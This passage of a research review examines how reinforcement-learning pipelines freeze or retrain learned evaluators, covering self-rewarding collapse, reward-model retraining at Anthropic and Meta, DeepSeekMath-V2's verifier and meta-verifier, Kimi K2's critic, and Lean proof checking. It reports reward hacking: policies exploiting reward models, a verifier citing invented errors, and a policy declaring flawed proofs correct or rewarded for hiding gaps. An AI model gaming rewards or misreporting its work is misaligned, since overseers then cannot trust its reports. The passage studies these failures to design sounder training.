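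In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), policies rewarded for matching their own majority answer initially performed about as well as policies trained on true answers, but later learned to be consistent at the expense of being correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes the end point as a policy that gives only the initial majority answer. *Co-RL* (2026) also reports collapse after prolonged training with this reward.

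*Co-rewarding* (2025) made training more stable by separating the reward from the current policy and adding supervision from a second view of the data. A reward can therefore be too closely tied to the policy as well as too far behind it.

Collapse alone doesn't prove that a learned evaluator has failed. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, using a program's grades of their code as the reward. Their success rates rose within tens of training steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. In overoptimisation the evaluator's score keeps rising, but here the measure that training was supposed to raise fell. Because a program graded the code, a learned evaluator's misjudgments can't explain the fall. Some collapses in self-rewarding loops may therefore also come from the training algorithm.

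### Preferences from outside

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, tested what a self-grading model needs to learn from outside. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to write responses and to rank them, using reasoning problems with known answers, open-ended instructions and preference data in which the correct ranking was known. For open-ended instructions, the model's own scores served as the reward. They then varied the mixture and tested the model as a judge on RewardBench, a benchmark of response comparisons:

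| Judge | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2 |
| Trained on reasoning problems and instructions, without preferences | 62.4 |
| Trained on preferences and instructions | 84.7 |
| Trained on preferences and reasoning problems | 85.2 |
| Separate reward model trained on preferences | 83.6 |

Without preference data, the model learned little about judging, even though it graded its own responses for much of its training. Lu and colleagues limit this conclusion to training that starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. A model that already judges well might need less preference data.

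With all three kinds of data, the self-grading policy also scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, against 42.2 for a policy trained with the separate, frozen reward model. The evaluator's continued learning was not the only difference between the two systems, since the combined model also learned to judge from reasoning problems. Still, the result shows that a shared evaluator can work when part of its training has correct labels. Wang and colleagues similarly warn in their survey that, without such labels, a policy and an evaluator trained together may develop the same blind spots.

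Other self-rewarding experiments fit this pattern. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the judge tended to give higher scores as training went on, until most responses scored near the maximum and it could hardly separate them. It improved little at judging other models' responses. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found only limited gains from a model's written grades, and one measure of response quality fell from 26.7% to 24.0% over the rounds.

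*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had more success. Over four rounds, its models got better at both solving problems and judging mathematical steps, without any new judging examples. But they had first learned from a small set of judging examples, so this loop also began with outside information.

RewardBench and similar tests check only the judge. A policy could train under an accurate judge and still improve only on prompts like those used in training. The version of EvoRubrics without reference rubrics may be an example, since its policy improved on the medical benchmark used in training but got worse on a second one. Applying a gold standard only to questions like those used in training would have missed that decline.

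## Reports from working training pipelines

Companies that train large models also have to decide whether to freeze a learned evaluator, retrain it or do without one. Their reports describe the choice and often explain it, but seldom include a second run that differs only in that choice, because training a large model twice is expensive. The reports are therefore better evidence of which failures developers encountered than of how much each remedy helped.

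### Weekly retraining in early assistants

Anthropic was already retraining its evaluators regularly in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues, measured how far a reward model's score could be trusted. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. Early in training, both models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did. With larger reward models, the two scores stayed close through more training. Bai and colleagues attributed the gap to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses.

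To remedy this, they had crowdworkers talk to the best policy so far and choose between pairs of its responses. About once a week, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the whole collection. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

Their report includes a controlled comparison, which is unusual for a report of this kind. They trained one policy against a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of early models' responses. The second policy's reward model learned from the same number of comparisons, but only a third came from that collection. Another third compared responses picked by best-of-*n* sampling, and the rest compared responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers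 clearly preferred the second policy. The two policies were also trained on different prompts, drawn from their respective collections, but the amount of data can't explain the result.

Better responses were also harder to rank. The final reward model was trained on comparisons from the early models, best-of-*n* sampling and the newest policies. On held-out comparisons, it agreed with crowdworkers 74% of the time for the early models, 70% for best-of-*n* sampling and 67% for the newest policies. Good responses probably differ less from one another, and people may disagree about them more. An evaluator's accuracy can therefore fall as the policy improves, even if the evaluator is trained on the newer policy's responses.

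Fixing one failure required asking the crowdworkers a different question. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. To collect data on harm, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the *more* harmful of two responses. A policy could learn a lot from these comparisons about what to avoid, but very little about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The policy's harmlessness scores had already reached the top of the range in that data. More comparisons of the same kind would not have filled the gap, even if the latest policy had written the responses. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on more prompts that called for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

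Meta's developers trained five successive versions of the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of open-weight models, and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. They explain that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's data, so they gathered comparisons of the latest versions' responses before each new round.

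Meta also built the reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model, so that the two would share the information learned in pretraining. Otherwise, Meta's researchers reasoned, the reward model might favour hallucinations. For example, an invented historical quotation may score well if the policy has the information to identify it as invented but the reward model doesn't. The shared checkpoint was meant to prevent such missing distinctions, while the weekly comparisons were meant to correct the reward model's errors on inputs it misjudged. Meta used both remedies throughout, so the results don't show how much either contributed.

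### A verifier for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, combines the same two remedies for a harder kind of evaluation. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that writes rigorous proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Comparing final answers would not work, because many theorems have no final answer and a correct answer can follow from a bad argument, so they trained a verifier to evaluate the proofs.

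They began with 17,503 competition problems that called for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, the verifier's reward is

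$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its answer follows the required format. This reward has a loophole. Suppose that a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove. A verifier that gives it 0 and complains about an imaginary arithmetic error earns the full reward of 1. Its score is right, but anyone who tried to repair the proof by following its comments would be misled.

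Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the faults reported by the verifier exist and whether they justify its score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade supported by an invented error earned little or nothing. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to satisfy it.

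### Rewarding a policy for finding its own errors

The policy, which Shao and colleagues call the proof generator, then trained against the verifier. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

Here *R*_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*_Z measures the self-assessment: how close the policy's own score comes to the verifier's, multiplied by a meta-verification score for the reasons the policy gives. If the format is correct and the reasons are good, the extreme cases earn the following:

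| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't find a proof does better to report that, and its best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before answering. This works as intended as long as the verifier detects faults at least as well as the policy does.

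The second row also covers the case where the policy detects a fatal gap in its proof and the verifier misses it. The policy earns 0.76 if it reports the gap and gives itself a score of 0, but 1 if it hides the gap and gives itself a score of 1. A policy that had outgrown its verifier would therefore lose almost a quarter of the reward for correctly reporting the gap.

The order of training reduces this danger. In each round, the developers trained the verifier first and then initialized the policy from its weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the previous round's abilities to write and to check proofs. They produced this checkpoint by *rejection fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate outputs that have passed a filter. The verifier therefore inherits much of what the policy has learned, including any new distinctions that survive the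 merger. It can fall behind the policy within a round, but the next round starts from shared weights. Llama 2's reward model inherited knowledge from the chat model in a similar way, though Meta's stated concern was knowledge from pretraining.

Shared weights don't guarantee good judgment. The policy that declared flawed proofs correct had started from the verifier's weights, so a network that has learned to find faults can still overlook them when it writes. The verifier needs labelled proofs to learn to use the distinctions it inherits.

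### Labels without annotators

Those labels become harder to obtain as the policy improves, because people need more time to find subtler errors. At first Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof several times and showed the possible faults to human annotators. They then automated the procedure:

1. The verifier analyses a proof *n* times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives *m* opinions. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
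3. If at least *k* valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault survives review, the proof gets a 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

If each analysis finds a particular fault with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* analyses finds it is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a single analysis has only a 5% chance (*q*) of finding the fault, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 96% of the time. Training the verifier on the resulting labels can teach it to find such faults in one attempt.

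The same arithmetic explains the need for the meta-verifier. If the verifier reports a nonexistent fault in a sound proof 5% of the time, there is the same 96% chance that at least one of 64 analyses will contain a false alarm. Reviewing a specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for faults, and Shao and colleagues found that models also learned to do it from fewer examples.

But the meta-verifier reviews only objections. If every analysis misses a fault, the proof enters the training data with a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs with that fault. If each of 64 analyses has a 0.1% chance of finding a fault, all of them miss it about 94% of the time. The procedure is therefore good at correcting errors on inputs that the verifier sometimes judges correctly, but it can reinforce the verifier's failure to recognize a kind of fault.

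In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. Such checks can find errors that the verifier always misses, unless the experts miss them too.

### Who graded the proofs

The results provide a further check, because mathematicians graded most of the competition proofs:

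| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part of a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam competition 2024 | 11 of 12 solved; 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
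| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own final verifier |
| Olympiad Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rise as the model revises its proofs | Its own final verifier |

The best human score on that Putnam competition was 90. Both olympiad results were at the level of a gold medal.

The last two rows are weaker evidence. Of the three models compared on the in-house problems, only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained against this line of verifiers, so a blind spot the verifiers share would raise its score but not the others'. The olympiad and Putnam results don't have this problem, and they are more informative still because of how the model produced the proofs. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then kept the 64 best-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a revision for every pair, producing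 512 new proofs. It repeated this up to 16 times, or until one proof passed all 64 analyses.

Searching thousands of proofs for the highest score puts the same kind of pressure on the evaluator that made gold scores fall in the experiments with frozen evaluators. But here the experts agreed that the winning proofs were complete for 20 of the 24 problems. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. A search guided by one of the weaker verifiers from *Hard2Verify* would probably have ended with a convincing but incorrect proof. The test is small, though, and covers competition problems, whose proofs are much shorter than research proofs.

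Shao and colleagues report no run with a frozen verifier, so their results don't isolate the benefit of retraining the verifier. With the meta-verifier and the same amount of search, the first verifier might have done nearly as well or much worse. Controlled comparisons such as PRIME's suggest that a frozen evaluator would have lost accuracy, but those comparisons used smaller models and tasks with known answers.

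### A critic that learns from checkable tasks

Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, gets its new labels from tasks that a program can grade. The announcement on the website of Kimi, Moonshot's assistant, describes one system for two kinds of task. For mathematics and competition programming, a program checks the result. For tasks such as writing a research report, the model acts as its own critic and judges its responses against rubrics. (This critic is a judge and not a value head, although developers use the same word for both.)

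The critic compares responses in pairs. Some of its rubrics describe general values, others are meant to prevent the policy from exploiting the critic, and human annotators wrote more for particular situations. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the model to judge responses, using a mix of public and in-house preference data.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot continually updates the critic on the policy's latest responses to the checkable tasks, to keep the critic's judgments accurate for the current policy. As in ARCO and PRIME, the labels come from known answers, so they stay correct as the policy improves.

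The labels cover only checkable tasks, but the critic's judgments matter on other kinds of task. Learning to spot a false step in a calculation may well help a critic spot a false inference in a research report, but it is less likely to help with tone or with choosing what to leave out. Without preference data, the self-grading model of Lu and colleagues learned little about judging. Kimi K2's critic started with such data, so it had some knowledge of these qualities, but the checkable tasks can't show whether that knowledge still applies to what the policy now writes. Moonshot's announcement includes no comparison with a critic that stopped learning.

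### Half old data, half new

A more recent research system handles the same problem with labels from an outside model. *CineEvolve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan videos made of several shots, with the same network acting as both director and critic. The director writes a plan and calls an image generator to draw a storyboard. The critic points out shots that are inconsistent or don't fit the story, and rates how serious each fault is.

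In each round, the researchers train the critic first. They then freeze a copy of it and use that copy, along with a separate judge that scores the story's coherence, to reward the director. The trained director then draws new storyboards, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labels their faults. The critic's next training set is half these new examples and half examples from the previous set. After three rounds of replacement, about an eighth of the original examples remain.

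The reason Zhang and colleagues give is that the director's mistakes change, so old examples stop representing them. This reason has nothing to do with new concepts. Keeping some old examples is also a sensible precaution. In the robot-arm experiments of Huang and colleagues, a classifier retrained on one round of successes began to accept every failure. However, the critic's labels can be no better than Gemini's judgment.

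Zhang and colleagues also found that training can go wrong even if the critic is accurate. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group. Suppose a storyboard scores 0.8, and four attempts to revise it score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The last is above the group's average of 0.55, so the algorithm reinforces it, although it made the storyboard worse. They therefore also compare revisions with the original storyboard and with the policy's past performance.

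### When developers avoid learned evaluators

Retraining is expensive, and some developers have avoided learned evaluators where possible. Ten months before DeepSeekMath-V2, the same company published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on one of the first open-weight reasoning models. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards computed only by rules. These rules compared final answers to mathematics problems with known answers, ran code against test cases, and checked the format of responses. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

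The developers give two reasons for not using learned reward models for reasoning tasks. They had observed that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, whether the models score final results or individual steps. Retraining the reward models to prevent this would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. They considered retraining too demanding when a rule would do, but didn't claim that it fails.

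The developers needed learned evaluators for general conversation. For helpfulness, they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. They trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 labelled prompts.

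Even so, they used these models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit them. This remedy is similar to stopping early in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as the policy, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. It was trained on only 66,000 pairs, so it more probably misjudged kinds of responses it had rarely seen.

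The short exposure seemed to be enough for a large gain, as the model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 over the final stage. But DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, and the benchmark also uses a language model as its judge. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model's answers more closely matching how such judges grade.

A rule that rewards only the final answer cannot distinguish good arguments from bad ones, and more training data would not change that. Wang and colleagues argue that such a rule can encourage a policy to guess, or to invent reasoning that leads to the right answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 returned to a learned evaluator for that reason.

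Another option is to repair a learned evaluator before training begins. *Reward Engine* (2026), a research method for agents that use tools, tests a reward against counterexamples and repairs it when it fails. It accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases correctly, then keeps the reward frozen during use. This should remove errors that someone can anticipate, but the Atari experiments with finished reward models suggest that a new policy may still find others.

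### A fixed evaluator that nobody trained

When the goal is a correct proof, a frozen evaluator can judge work far beyond anything its designers understood. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking. In Lean, the best-known language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

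In November 2026, Lean's users applied this check to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the help of the company's AI model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certificate rests on four findings:

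1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

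Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that one independent checker checked the whole export in about 28 minutes. Nobody had to understand the proof's new ideas before it could be checked. The communities write that they look forward to mathematicians explaining those ideas.

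A proof of this size surely contains concepts that no earlier proof used. The checker can handle them without retraining because whoever writes a formal proof has to define each new concept in terms of older ones, and ultimately in terms that the kernel already accepts. In de Blanc's scheme, somebody has to find a map φ from the new ontology to the old one, and the match may be only approximate. In Lean, the definitions are that map, and the prover supplies them with the proof. They are exact, and the checker rejects any term that lacks one. A fixed vocabulary is therefore sufficient for a goal that can be stated fully in it, such as "every step follows from the axioms", but not for "this letter is tactful", because nobody knows how to define tact in terms that a program can check.

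The checker can still contain errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof, so the communities used several checkers. Two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Learned evaluators offer no comparable protection. Even the process reward models that Choudhury trained as an ensemble probably shared a mistake.

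The harder part is making sure that the formal statement expresses what people want to know. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena post, as quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. The corollary is impressive in its own right, but even if Lean verifies it correctly, the conjecture remains unchecked. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, a statement vetted by experts was already in Mathlib before the proof appeared.
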